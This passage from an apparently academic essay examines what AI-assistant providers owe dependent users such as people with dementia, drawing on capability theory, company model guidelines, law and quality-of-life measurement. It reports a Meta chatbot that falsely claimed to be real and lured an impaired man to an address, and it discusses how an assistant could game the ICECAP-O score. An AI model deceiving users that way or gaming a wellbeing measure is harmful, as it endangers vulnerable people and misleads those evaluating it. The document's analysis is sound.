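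Anna has claims too. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay argues that people who look after dependants become vulnerable themselves, because they give up time, income and rest, and that others owe them support in return. Suppose the assistant calls Anna whenever Ruth fails to answer within ten minutes, and this happens six times during Anna's workday. The provider has then met its duty to Ruth by giving Anna a job she never accepted. Anna can refuse the calls, and the assistant should then have someone else to contact.

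Anna can insist on keeping her job and her sleep, and on an honest account of what the assistant cannot do, so that she can plan around it. Her claims don't entitle her to put a camera in her mother's kitchen just to ease her own worry. If the only way to avoid the camera were for Anna to give up work, both women would have an important capability at stake, and the council would have a strong reason to pay for a daily visitor.

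### The risk of excluding disabled users

Heavy duties could harm the people they are meant to protect. Suppose each dependent user pays a provider £60 a year but needs extra support that costs £100. The provider loses at least £40 a year on each of them, so it has a reason to turn them away. It could do this without saying so, by adding a difficult registration test or no longer making the product easy to use.

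The same support costs £2 each when spread over all 10,000 users. A competitor that excluded the 200 could still undercut the price by £2, so the duty has to bind every provider, or public money has to pay for part of it. Britain's Equality Act already requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which makes open exclusion harder. The risk of an unpredictable lawsuit may deter companies more than a known cost of £100, so clear duties would be better for Ruth than vague ones.

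Restricting a service for everyone is also risky. Xu and colleagues warn that when a well-supervised product refuses to comfort people, they often move to a less supervised one instead of finding human company. Ruth might end up with an app that has no rules about older users. The best duties are therefore those that a company can meet for all its users through product design, without finding out who is impaired.

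### Five duties, graded

Five duties follow from the argument, but they are not equally strict.

| Duty of the provider | Strength | What can outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not push a user below a threshold | Strict | Only a comparable threat to someone's central capabilities |
| Do not exploit reliance | Strict | Nothing that the provider gains |
| Leave decisions with the user | Strong | An emergency, the user's own earlier instruction, or a person with legal authority |
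| Do not remove valued options | Moderate | The user's informed agreement, or a good reason to change the product if an adequate substitute exists |
| Give notice and continuity | Grows with reliance | An urgent security problem can shorten the notice, but help with moving is still due |

The duty not to push anyone below a threshold comes from London and Heidari's threshold condition and holds even if the provider never invited users to rely on the assistant. It covers only what the provider causes. The provider breaks it if Ruth goes hungry because a new version of the assistant no longer asks whether she has had lunch, but not if her disease makes her too confused to eat regularly. Ruth can't waive the duty by accepting the terms of service, because a threshold is meant to protect a minimum that can't be bargained away.

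Exploitation means using Ruth's reliance for someone else's material gain. The ban on it can be strict because a provider that obeys it loses only profits it had no good claim to. London and Heidari mention "dark patterns", designs that steer users towards choices that serve the company, sometimes without any false statements. A farewell message that makes Ruth feel guilty about logging off would be one. A useful test is whether the company would treat her the same way if she could easily leave. A company fails this test if it would raise the price only for customers who can't manage without their reminders.

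The duty to leave decisions with the user includes supported decision-making. This duty ranks above the duty to preserve options because a provider can often replace a lost option, but nobody can give Ruth back a decision that someone else made for her.

Under London and Heidari's best-lives condition, removing options people value is as serious as pushing someone below a threshold. That is too strict for a product with many users, because a provider that could never withdraw a feature anybody valued could hardly ever change anything. The provider should find out which features dependent users rely on, keep those where it reasonably can, and offer a substitute where it can't. Removing the recipe reader matters more than removing a set of cartoon voices, except when someone depends on the voices, such as a man with a speech impairment who uses them to make his friends laugh.

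How much notice a provider should give before ending a service depends on how long the service takes to replace. Suppose Anna needs two weeks to find and set up a new assistant, and Ruth then needs six weeks to get used to it while the old one still runs. Ruth needs at least eight weeks' notice, while the accountant needs only an afternoon. A provider that can't tell users like Ruth from users like the accountant should give everyone at least eight weeks. It should also export Ruth's records, including her own account of what she wants, in a form that a competitor can read.

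Companies have sometimes given much less notice. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users had grown attached to, on the day it launched GPT-5. After protests, it restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

A bankrupt company can't keep a promise to keep its service running. Embodied, an American firm that sold an $800 companion robot for children, announced in December 2024 that it was closing and that the robots would stop working because they depended on its servers. It later released software that let owners run the robots from their own computers. For products people depend on, a regulator could require companies to plan such a release in advance, or to set aside money to keep the servers running for a few months. Goodin's account supports such a rule, because he thinks others must step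 in when those with the main responsibility fail.

### What is good to do but not owed

London and Heidari distinguish the minimum an interaction must meet to be permissible from help that deserves credit. A provider that keeps Ruth's dinners possible has done what it owes her. If its assistant also teaches her a new dish or finds her a cooking club, that is admirable, but she has no grounds for complaint if it doesn't.

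Ruth may be entitled to help from someone other than the AI assistant's provider. If she has no company at all, she falls below the threshold for affiliation and the government owes her support, perhaps a place at a day centre. The provider's duty is to avoid making her isolation worse.

Optional help can also turn into a duty. The provider did not have to offer medication reminders, but once Ruth has thrown away her pill chart because the reminders work so well, the provider can't just stop them. The common law treats rescuers similarly. A stranger on the beach usually has no legal duty to swim out, but one who begins a rescue must not carelessly leave the swimmer worse off. Such a duty could discourage companies from offering useful features, though a duty limited to notice and an orderly handover would discourage them less than a duty to provide reminders forever.

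### Vulnerability in situations

How much care a provider owes also depends on what is happening in a conversation. Xu and colleagues propose assessing situations instead of sorting users into groups. They describe a *vulnerability situation* as a combination of the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the direction of the relationship, and product features such as permanent memory and constant availability. Ruth is in no special danger when she asks at noon which butter to buy, but she may be in danger when she asks at two in the morning, for the tenth time, whether Anna is stealing from her.

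They distinguish five kinds of situation, and in each a kind reply can do harm in a different way:

- **Physical:** someone's safety is at risk, and soothing words delay the call for help.
- **Emotional:** the user is struggling to control distress, and endless reassurance makes her need more of it.
- **Cognitive:** the user can't easily check a false belief, and sympathetic agreement confirms it.
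- **Autonomy:** the user's decisions gradually pass to the system, or she makes them under pressure she doesn't notice.
- **Relational:** attachment to the system crowds out other people.

A conversation can belong to several kinds at once, and the most urgent kind takes priority. If Ruth says that her chest hurts and that only the assistant understands her, the assistant should tell her to call an ambulance before addressing her attachment to it.

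This fits Goodin's account, in which a person is vulnerable to someone and with respect to something. Xu and colleagues take a similar idea from the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who describes vulnerability as layers that can come and go, and rejects using the term to label a kind of person. Ruth is vulnerable to the provider with respect to her tablets, but not her opinion of the neighbours, which she can defend herself.

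In their framework, group membership can increase protection before there is other evidence and give extra weight to evidence that appears later. Their main example is children, who may learn what to expect of a relationship from thousands of conversations with a system, none of which looks alarming. They object only to letting membership alone decide, so that everyone on a list gets restrictions and everyone else gets nothing.

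They set four limits on the assessment. A system should infer no more than its reply requires, let each assessment expire, allow the user to contest it, and prefer measures that are proportionate and reversible. If Ruth suspects Anna of theft, for instance, the assistant can decline to agree without deciding whether Ruth has dementia.

The rule about expiry conflicts with another part of their argument. They say that harmful attachment shows only across many conversations, so a system that forgets every assessment would never detect it developing. Ruth's memory loss also persists from one day to the next. One solution is for the assistant to store facts but not judgments. It could keep a diary of the evenings Ruth spent with friends, which she can read and correct, without recording that she is "isolated".

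The rule that systems should never treat agreement as authorisation in an autonomy situation also needs adjusting. Someone who is under pressure, or who has gradually handed over her judgment, may indeed agree cheerfully. But taken literally, the rule would stop a user who relies heavily on the assistant from authorising anything, including cancelling her own subscription. It would be better for systems to ask for stronger evidence of her wishes as the consequences become harder to undo.

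Xu and colleagues acknowledge that current systems cannot reliably recognise these situations and respond to them, and their framework has not been tested empirically. A provider should therefore start with protections that work even when the system misreads the situation, such as honest answers, an easy way to leave and a person to phone.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a description of how their models should behave. Both descriptions contain ideas close to the capability approach, but neither sets Nussbaum's central capabilities as the goal.

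*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and conduct that Anthropic intends for its model, Claude, and the company uses the text in training. It permits forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. But Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in the person's interest, and when someone turns to it for emotional support, it should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

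This is very close to a test of considered values, and it works well for Ruth's bills, which she is happy to hand over, and her cooking, which she isn't. But it sets no minimum. If Ruth decided on reflection that the assistant was all the company she needed, relying on it alone would pass the test. Under the capability approach, she could spend every evening with the assistant, but someone would still have to make sure she could see her friends if she changed her mind.

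Askell and colleagues treat vulnerability as one factor in weighing possible harms. They say Claude should take more care in consumer products than when a developer uses the bare model, because vulnerable people are more likely to be using a consumer product. This approach avoids the need to diagnose Ruth. They also warn against paternalism. When an adult chooses something legal but dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect her decision. They add that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, which counts against protecting disabled users by refusing to serve them.

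OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five core values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions can't cover every situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work they can rely on.

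The value of human agency is the closest either company comes to a capability aim, since it concerns what people can do and not just what they ask for. But it has no threshold or list of capabilities, and faithfulness to intent remains the foundation. Agency and faithfulness could conflict if Ruth asked the assistant to make every decision about her meals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec.

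OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues against giving a model any such aim to pursue on its own judgment. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be ruling on morality for everyone. This is a good reason not to let an assistant enforce Nussbaum's list against Ruth's wishes, but it does not count against the five duties, which limit what the company may do to her without restricting her choices.

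Companies can also test whether their models encourage reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that an update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

The companies wrote all of this guidance for themselves and can rewrite it. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* argues that Anthropic should add enforceable protections and outside scrutiny. Citing the history of social media, the Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, warns that lofty language raises expectations that companies later fail to meet under commercial pressure. Anthropic's text also covers only its general-access models, so an assistant built on one of its specialised models might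 follow different rules. Both companies' documents describe how a model should behave, so Ruth would have to look elsewhere for a promise about how long the service will last.

### What the law requires

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The largest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

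The effect alone is enough to trigger the ban, so nobody has to prove that the company meant to take advantage of Ruth. That makes the ban stronger than a rule against deliberate exploitation, but it covers only part of what a provider owes. An assistant that nudged her into buying £30 of unwanted groceries each month might never cause significant harm, and the ban does not require notice before a service closes. It aims to prevent serious injury and doesn't mention promoting capabilities.

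China's rules are more detailed about companionship. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. The final wording may differ. Under the draft, providers would have to help older users name an emergency contact, and notify that person if the user's life, health or property were in danger. Providers could not simulate an older user's relatives, or design a service to replace social contact or make people dependent. They would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and give notice before withdrawing features.

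The last provision comes closer to a duty of continuity than anything in the EU ban, though the draft doesn't set a notice period that would suit someone like Ruth. The provision on relatives shows the weakness of protecting people by group. It would deny a healthy man of 70 an imitation of his late wife's voice but allow one for a confused man of 50 with a brain injury. The duty to report danger to property might also become intrusive if a provider treated every unusual purchase as an emergency. Like the EU ban, the draft aims to prevent harm and dependence, and it names no capabilities to protect.

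### The man who went to meet a chatbot

In August 2025 Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey. He had been cognitively impaired since a stroke several years earlier and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. He had been talking on Facebook Messenger to "Big sis Billie", a chatbot Meta had created with a young woman's persona. It flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real, and invited him to an apartment in New York, giving him an address and a door code.

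His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of going, and the police said they couldn't stop him. He set off one evening in March with a suitcase, fell in a car park on the way to the train, and died three days later from injuries to his head and neck. Meta declined to comment to Reuters on his death or explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. Reuters also found that the company's internal standards did not restrict such claims or proposals to meet in person.

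Detecting his impairment would have required little inference, because he had written that he had suffered a stroke and was confused. In Xu and colleagues' terms, he was in a cognitive and a relational situation from early on, and in a physical one once he planned to travel. But the most important protection, barring chatbots from claiming to be real people or inviting users to real addresses, would have kept him safe from this invitation even if the system had detected none of this.

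Meta clearly failed in its duty to leave decisions with the user. An adult may choose to travel to meet someone his family disapproves of, but he based that choice on a falsehood that Meta's product had told him and that he was badly placed to check. Messages at the top of the chat said that AI had generated the replies, but they did not cancel the chatbot's own assurances. Under Anthropic's rules, a company that builds a persona on Claude can give it another name and personality, but can't have it claim to be human when someone sincerely asks.

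It is less certain that Meta also exploited him. A flirtatious persona may keep people talking, which benefits a company that earns money from their attention, but the published messages don't show how much Meta earned from such conversations or whether it designed the persona with lonely people in mind. The threshold duty is also harder to apply. He lost his life, the first capability on Nussbaum's list, but the immediate cause was a fall that could have happened on the way to visit a real friend. Although Meta could not have predicted the fall, it could have predicted that some users would believe the invitation and that a few of them would be unfit to travel alone.

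Neither the European nor the Chinese rules applied where he lived. Under the AI Act, a regulator would have had to show that the chatbot exploited a vulnerability due to his age or disability, and Meta might have disputed this because the persona flirted with all sorts of users. The Chinese draft would have required a clear reminder that he was talking to an AI, and might have given his wife a warning if he had named her as his emergency contact. A truthful answer from the chatbot would have been simpler than either, and Meta would have owed him that even if he had never had a stroke.

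## Measuring whether an assistant supports capabilities

A provider that must not push Ruth below a threshold or take away options she values needs a way to check whether it has done either. Satisfaction ratings and counts of completed tasks are easy to collect, but neither measures what she could have done. As with her skipped lunch, a log with no dinners for friends since March would look the same whether Ruth had lost interest in entertaining, her friends had stopped accepting invitations, or someone had locked the stove.

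Researchers have to measure the options Ruth has but doesn't use indirectly, because an observer can see only what she does. They can ask her what she is able to do, check whether the conditions for doing it exist, or offer her a real chance to do it and see what happens. Asking is the easiest method, and researchers have already tried it with people who have dementia.

### Five questions for older people

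ICECAP-O is a questionnaire for people aged 65 and over, based on Sen's capability approach. Health economists in Britain developed it to compare health and social care services whose benefits go beyond health. Its five questions cover attachment (love and friendship), security (freedom from worry about the future), role (the chance to do things that make one feel valued), enjoyment, and control (independence). Each question has four possible answers, giving 1,024 combinations.

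*Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* (Flynn, Louviere and colleagues, 2008) lists a weight for each of the 20 answers. The weights come from interviews with people over 65 in England, who looked at 16 descriptions of a life and picked the best and worst feature of each. A person's score is the sum of the weights for her five answers, and ranges from 0 if she gives the lowest answer every time to 1 if she gives the highest.

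Suppose Ruth answers before she has an assistant, and we can also see how she would answer after six months with each of the two assistants we distinguished using London and Heidari's conditions. A helps her shop and cook, and her friends come to dinner again. B orders ready meals and reports to Anna, who worries less and rings every evening for a chat, but Ruth does less for herself.

| Attribute | Before | With A | With B |
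|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | a little (0.134) | a lot (0.233) | a lot (0.233) |
| Security | some concern (0.066) | some concern (0.066) | some concern (0.066) |
| Role | a few things (0.130) | many things (0.179) | a few things (0.130) |
| Enjoyment | a lot (0.164) | a lot (0.164) | a lot (0.164) |
| Control | many things (0.185) | many things (0.185) | a few things (0.108) |
| Score | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

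A is clearly better, but B also counts as a slight improvement, because the extra affection outweighs the lost independence.

### What the score rewards

Improvements at the lowest levels raise the score most. Moving from no love and friendship to a little adds 0.147, while moving from a lot to all that a person wants adds only 0.021. A developer who wanted to raise the average score would therefore start with the users who have least, much as they would if the aim were to bring every user up to a threshold.

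But the score also lets strength in some capabilities make up for a lack of another, which Nussbaum rules out. Someone who is "unable to be at all independent" but gives the best answer to every other question scores 0.74, more than Ruth did before she had any help. An assistant that made every decision for a cheerful, sociable and carefree user could score well. Developers should report the five answers separately and treat a fall to the lowest answer on any of them as a failure, whatever the total.

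The wording of the questions can also distort scores. The questions on attachment and enjoyment concern how much a person can have of what she wants. A woman who has stopped wanting visitors can truthfully say that she has all the friendship she wants, so adaptive preferences can raise her score. The question on control can produce a score that is too low, because a wheelchair user who directs a paid helper runs his own life but may still hesitate to call himself "completely independent".

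The weights are open to dispute. Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer (2020), in *Happy with Your Capabilities?*, derived another set from an online survey of 516 people in the UK aged 70 and over. They estimated how much less satisfied people were with their own lives at each lower answer, rather than asking which features of a life people would prefer. On their weights, going from independence in many things to independence in a few lowers the score by 0.149, about twice the published figure of 0.077. A still raises Ruth's score, from 0.55 to 0.68, but B now lowers it, from 0.55 to 0.47.

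Both sets of weights have problems. The published weights reflect what people imagine about lives they may never have led. The rival weights reflect experience, but they bring satisfaction back into a measure meant to avoid it, and they give less weight to losses that people get used to. Himmler and colleagues acknowledge that Sen objected to this, and recommend using both sets. A developer who did so could claim success for A but not for B.

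Both sets are also averages across many people. Ruth may care far more about feeling valued than the typical respondent, and the score does not reflect that. The score also cannot be used to choose between a longer life and a freer one, because 0 represents having no capability rather than being dead. Flynn and colleagues tried placing death on the scale and found that only 26% of respondents clearly fitted the assumptions this requires. At least 14% clearly violated them, and some people will not count any life as worse than death. So the score cannot show whether an assistant that prevents strokes by reminding people to take their tablets does more good than one that brings back their dinners.

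### Scores in nursing homes

*Quality of Life of Nursing Home Residents with Dementia* (Makai, Beckebans and colleagues, 2014) tested a German translation of the ICECAP-O at a nursing home with two sites. Eleven staff members answered for 95 residents, 60% of whom had severe dementia, and tried to give the answers each resident would have given. The average score was 0.63. *Validation of the Spanish Version of the ICECAP-O for Nursing Home Residents* (Sarabia-Cobo, Parás-Bravo and colleagues, 2017) found an average of 0.61 among 217 residents of eight Spanish homes, where nurses answered for them. The Spanish average was 0.72 for residents with mild dementia and 0.50 for those with severe dementia.

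Older people living at home average 0.81 to 0.84 in other studies. People usually move into nursing homes because they are already losing abilities, so the gap does not show that the homes take capabilities away. Both studies used the British weights because neither Germany nor Spain had its own.

The German scores closely followed what residents could physically do. Those who needed help with everyday activities such as washing averaged 0.58, and the others averaged 0.80. When Makai and colleagues considered several characteristics of the residents together, needing this help was the only one that still predicted the score. They regard the link as evidence that the questionnaire works, because losing independence reduces a person's opportunities. But the same link would appear if staff were only rating what they saw residents do. In that case, an assistant that let a bedridden man choose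 his visitors and his music might improve his life a good deal without changing his score.

Security did not fit the pattern, as it had almost no correlation in the German study with residents' health, their everyday activities or a questionnaire on quality of life in dementia. Sarabia-Cobo and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point people with dementia may stop worrying about the future. If so, Ruth's score could rise by 0.11 because she had lost the ability to think ahead. Anyone who uses ICECAP-O with people who have dementia should check whether a higher security score comes from a safer life or from worsening dementia.

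### Asking people with dementia

In *What does a “good life” mean for people living with dementia?*, Kinchin, Leroi and colleagues (2022) found only two studies that had given ICECAP-O directly to people with dementia living at home. Both found it reliable and valid when the dementia was mild or moderate.

In a later study, *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease*, Kinchin, Conlon and colleagues (2026) asked 23 people in Ireland to think aloud while they completed four questionnaires. Two questionnaires, including ICECAP-O, were about capability, and two were mainly about health. The researchers counted an error when, for example, someone misunderstood a question or gave an answer that contradicted what they had just said. Errors affected 13.7% to 18.3% of answers on the capability questionnaires and 5.1% to 8.4% on the other two.

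Misunderstanding the question caused 51.2% of the errors, while failing to recall something caused only 4.9%. Participants had trouble with abstract phrases, such as "doing things that make you feel valued", and with the difference between what they could do and what they did. Those with Lewy body dementia, which often affects attention early on, misunderstood the questions more often, while those with Alzheimer's disease had more difficulty choosing among the answers.

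Kinchin and colleagues suggest tying capability questions to concrete experiences. An interviewer could ask Ruth about the last time friends came to dinner, then whether she could invite them for next Saturday if she wanted to, and what might get in the way. This would take longer than ticking a box, but the interviewer would also learn what needs fixing. The study was small, and nobody has yet tested the suggestion. Still, more than four in five answers to the capability questions contained no error, which is a good reason to ask people like Ruth first.

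With help, many more people can answer questions about their own quality of life. *Assessing the feasibility of measuring residents' quality of life* (Towers, Rand and colleagues, 2025) studied 748 residents of English care homes. Staff completed ICECAP-O for them, and the average score was 0.73. Residents were also asked to answer a single question about their overall quality of life themselves if they could. Of the 613 answers, residents gave 14.9% without help and 57.3% with help, such as having the question read aloud. Staff gave the other 27.8% alone.

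These figures do not show that nearly three quarters of residents could complete ICECAP-O, because one general question is easier to answer than five about opportunities. But Towers and colleagues also report that 85% of residents in Australian homes, where such measurement is compulsory, answered a quality-of-life questionnaire by themselves or in an interview. A home that has staff complete every form is probably leaving out many residents who could answer for themselves.

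### Where proxies fail

*Agreement between Patient and Proxy Assessments of Quality of Life* (Davis, Hsiung and colleagues, 2016) compared the answers of 71 people who had mild cognitive impairment from damaged blood vessels with those of proxies, who were relatives, friends or paid carers who saw them every week and answered on their behalf. The averages were almost identical, 0.848 for the patients and 0.854 for the proxies.

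Within individual pairs, the two people hardly agreed. They gave the same answer on control in 52% of pairs and on role in only 32%. After correction for chance, agreement was close to zero on every attribute. Agreement was better on a health questionnaire, where at least 65% of pairs matched on every question, perhaps because a carer can see whether someone walks with difficulty but not whether she feels valued.

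Davis and colleagues asked the proxies for their own opinion, not for a guess at the patient's answer, so some of the disagreement is a difference of view. The disagreement still matters to anyone who wants to know about a particular person. Suppose two daughters rate their own mothers one level too high on control, and two others rate theirs one level too low. The average is right even though all four ratings are wrong. A developer who used the average to choose between two versions of an assistant might choose well, but a carer who used the individual ratings to decide who needed help would often choose the wrong person.

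Scores can also depend on who answers as the proxy. In the German home, staff with less than two years' experience gave an average score of 0.61, while those with more gave 0.68. Male staff gave lower scores than female staff, but higher ones once the researchers adjusted for how much help the residents needed. With only eleven staff, one or two people could have produced that difference. If a home introduced an assistant in the same month as it hired new nurses, the change of staff might hide the assistant's effect or be mistaken for one.

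Someone reading a completed form may not even know whose opinion it contains. *Construct validity of measures of care home resident quality of life* reports that nobody has formally adapted ICECAP-O for proxies and that English staff used the ordinary version. Towers and colleagues did not train the staff or record whether they had consulted the resident. It would be safer to ask proxies for facts, such as whether anyone visited or whether Ruth can reach the telephone, and to mark questions about her feelings as unanswered when nobody knows. This matters most when impairment is severe, because a person's silence is then easily mistaken for contentment.

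Anna can answer for herself. *A validation study of the ICECAP-O in informal carers* (Perry-Duxbury, van Exel and colleagues, 2019) used scores that 451 carers of people with dementia in eight European countries gave their own lives. Carers at risk of social isolation averaged 0.71 and the rest 0.81. Those who thought they could keep caring for less than two years averaged 0.72, against 0.81 for those who expected to continue longer. If Ruth's score rises while Anna's falls by the same amount, the assistant may just have moved the work from one to the other. A total would hide this, so the two scores should stay separate.

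### Checklists and audits

Even an accurate score does not show which feature of an assistant caused a change, so several philosophers and engineers have used lists of capabilities to examine the technology itself. In *Robots and human dignity* (2014), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey uses Nussbaum's list to identify when a care robot would expand the capabilities of frail older people and when it would restrict them. Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson had argued in *Robot Caregivers* (2010) that the capability approach should guide the design of such robots as well as their use.

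An inspector could turn some of Nussbaum's headings into questions about Ruth's assistant that have definite answers.

| Heading | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily health | Does she still eat on days when the service is down? | Records of outages, her fridge |
| Practical reason | Which decisions did the assistant make last month without asking her? | The log of its actions |
| Affiliation | Can she invite someone without anyone's permission? | A test invitation |
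| Control over one's environment | Can she turn off the reports to Anna herself? | The settings, with Ruth trying them |

The last row shows why the inspector should do more than read the manual. The manual may list a switch that is four menus deep, but Ruth may never find it. A checklist also doesn't specify how much support is enough, so two careful inspectors could disagree about the same assistant. Sharkey concludes that the capability approach needs further work and empirical study to fit it to the concerns of later life.

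Naomi Jacobs would start earlier, during design. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020) combines Nussbaum's theory with value sensitive design, an older method in which designers identify the values at stake, consult the people affected and adjust the technology. Jacobs thinks the older method needs an ethical theory because consultation alone does not show which of the values people express should shape the product. She demonstrates her version on an imagined therapy chatbot. The theory makes a practical difference for users with low expectations. If everyone in Ruth's position asks only for reliable ready meals, a designer who relies on consultation will supply them, but Jacobs's designer would also have to ask why nobody mentioned guests.

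Whom a designer consults matters just as much. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four kinds of robot, and analysed their comments using Nussbaum's capabilities and two other ethical theories. Caregivers were most positive about robots for deliveries and heavy physical work. They hoped that robots would give patients more autonomy, but worried about dependability and wanted human oversight. The survey is good evidence of what caregivers would accept, but it cannot show whether patients would feel freer.

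The audit in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* looks at how a system was built. Besides checking which conversion factors the designers assume, auditors ask how the design handles information about them. They follow four steps:

1. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the system.
2. Software searches the account for places where the design depends on users' circumstances.
3. Ethicists or social scientists inside the company study those places.
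4. They meet the developers to discuss what to change.

Such an audit could, for example, catch mistakes in how developers handle missing data. Ratti and Graves point out that a patient may have no recent test results because she had no transport to the clinic, because she ignored her doctor's advice, or because she was carefully testing herself at home. A developer who treats the gap as random loses information about why the results are missing. The company that makes Ruth's assistant might likewise treat conversations that break off halfway as noise. Some of them will come from people who forgot what they were asking, and if the developer deletes them, it will train the next version mainly on conversations with users who have good memories.

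The audit's main limitation is that the company audits itself. It also has no pass mark, because it is meant to make developers think about the design. A regulator would need something stricter, but could reasonably ask to see the account from the first step.

### Testing the model

Developers can test an AI model before anyone like Ruth uses it. HumanAgencyBench, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, tests for six ways a model can support its users' agency: asking clarifying questions, not trying to manipulate the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. Language models write the users' messages and grade the replies, so a developer can run thousands of tests cheaply.

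Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between companies. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. Support did not consistently improve with model capability or with more training in following instructions, so developers cannot assume that either will fix the problem. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, and their scores may differ.

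The six behaviours apply to Ruth. If she asks whether to sell her flat, the assistant should help her think about it and leave the decision to her. But a high score would not mean that her capabilities were safe. The benchmark grades a model's replies to simulated users, and Ruth's friendships could fade over a hundred evenings of good replies. Some of the behaviours would also suit her only some of the time. Encouraging a student to learn is usually right, but encouraging Ruth to learn how her tax is calculated might just upset her. The benchmark is best at ruling out bad models, and researchers have to study people's lives to find out whether a model that scores well helps them.

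### A trial that could separate the aims

Researchers could recruit people with early dementia who live at home and can consent, and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would get an assistant trained on users' approval, another would get one designed to preserve capabilities, and the third would continue with their usual support. The trial should last at least a year, because people who lose an option may complain for months before they adapt. Assessors should not know which group a participant is in.

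Satisfaction and completed tasks are easy to record, but measuring people's options takes more work. At the start of the year, an interviewer would help each participant list ten things they value being able to do. The list should include things they have recently given up and cover several of Nussbaum's central capabilities, so that it isn't limited to what they have learned to expect. At the end of the year, an assessor would pick three items at random and offer the participant a real chance to do each one with the assistant's help. Suppose one of Ruth's items is giving a dinner for friends. If she gives the dinner, the option was open. If she declines, the assessor would ask why and check whether her stove works, whether she has the money and whether her friends would come. If the reason is still unclear, the assessor should record the option as unknown.

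Measuring unaided ability requires taking the assistant away, which could frighten or endanger someone who relies on it. Liu and colleagues removed the AI from their online volunteers without warning, but nobody should do that to Ruth. The researchers would agree on a morning with her in advance and remind her that day. Her medication reminders and emergency calls would stay on, someone she trusts would sit with her, and the test would stop if she became distressed. She would try a few short tasks, such as planning a meal or ringing a friend. The group with no assistant shows how much ability people would have lost to the disease anyway.

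The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Average after a year | No assistant | Trained on approval | Designed for capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Weekly tasks done, out of 20 | 13 | 19 | 16 |
| Valued options open, out of 10 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Tasks managed unaided, out of 10 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The assistant trained on approval does better on the first two measures and worse on the last two. Its users have fewer options than people with no assistant, and they manage two fewer tasks alone. Because assignment to groups was random, the disease is unlikely to explain differences of this size in a large enough trial. A developer who aimed to satisfy users' actual preferences, or to make them feel content, would release this assistant, while one who aimed to protect capabilities would release the other.

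The researchers could also test the informed version of preference satisfaction by showing participants the table and asking which assistant they would choose. Some might knowingly choose the more convenient one, and a defender of informed preferences would then say that they should have it.

If all four measures ranked the assistants in the same order, satisfaction ratings could adequately replace the more expensive measures. If the capability assistant preserved users' options but reduced their ability to do tasks unaided, the verdict would depend on how reliable the service was and whether users cared about doing those tasks themselves. For that reason, the researchers should not combine the four measures into one number.

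A trial of this kind might need a few hundred people. Researchers need roughly 16*σ*²/*δ*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between them, where *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. In Davis and colleagues' study of mild impairment, *σ* for patients' own ICECAP-O scores was 0.11, so detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 77 people per group. If scores varied as widely as in the German nursing home, where *σ* was 0.20, it would take 256. Researchers would have to recruit extra people in either case, since some participants would become too ill to continue.

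### Whether to train on the measure

If a measure can show which assistant is better, a developer may want to train assistants to score well on it. Training on ICECAP-O could reward the wrong behavior. Persuading Ruth to stop worrying about the future would raise her score by 0.113, more than the 0.099 she would gain from having a lot of friendship instead of a little, and soothing her is far easier than providing friends. An assistant could also raise her score by talking her into wanting less company, or by asking the five questions just after a pleasant chat. Someone other than the assistant should ask her the questions, at a time the assistant cannot predict.

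Measures of options and unaided ability are harder to game, but an assistant could still raise its scores by drilling users in the tasks that assessors usually set, which would waste the users' time. Assessors should therefore vary the tasks and base them on what each person values.

Random error is a further difficulty for training. In an evaluation, one proxy's rating may be too high and another's too low, but the average over a few hundred people can still be useful. Training, however, depends on knowing which of the assistant's actions led to a better result for a particular user, and Ruth might complete a questionnaire four times a year while the assistant answers her thousands of times. If most of the variation in questionnaire answers came from who filled them in, the assistant would mainly learn to please the more generous raters.

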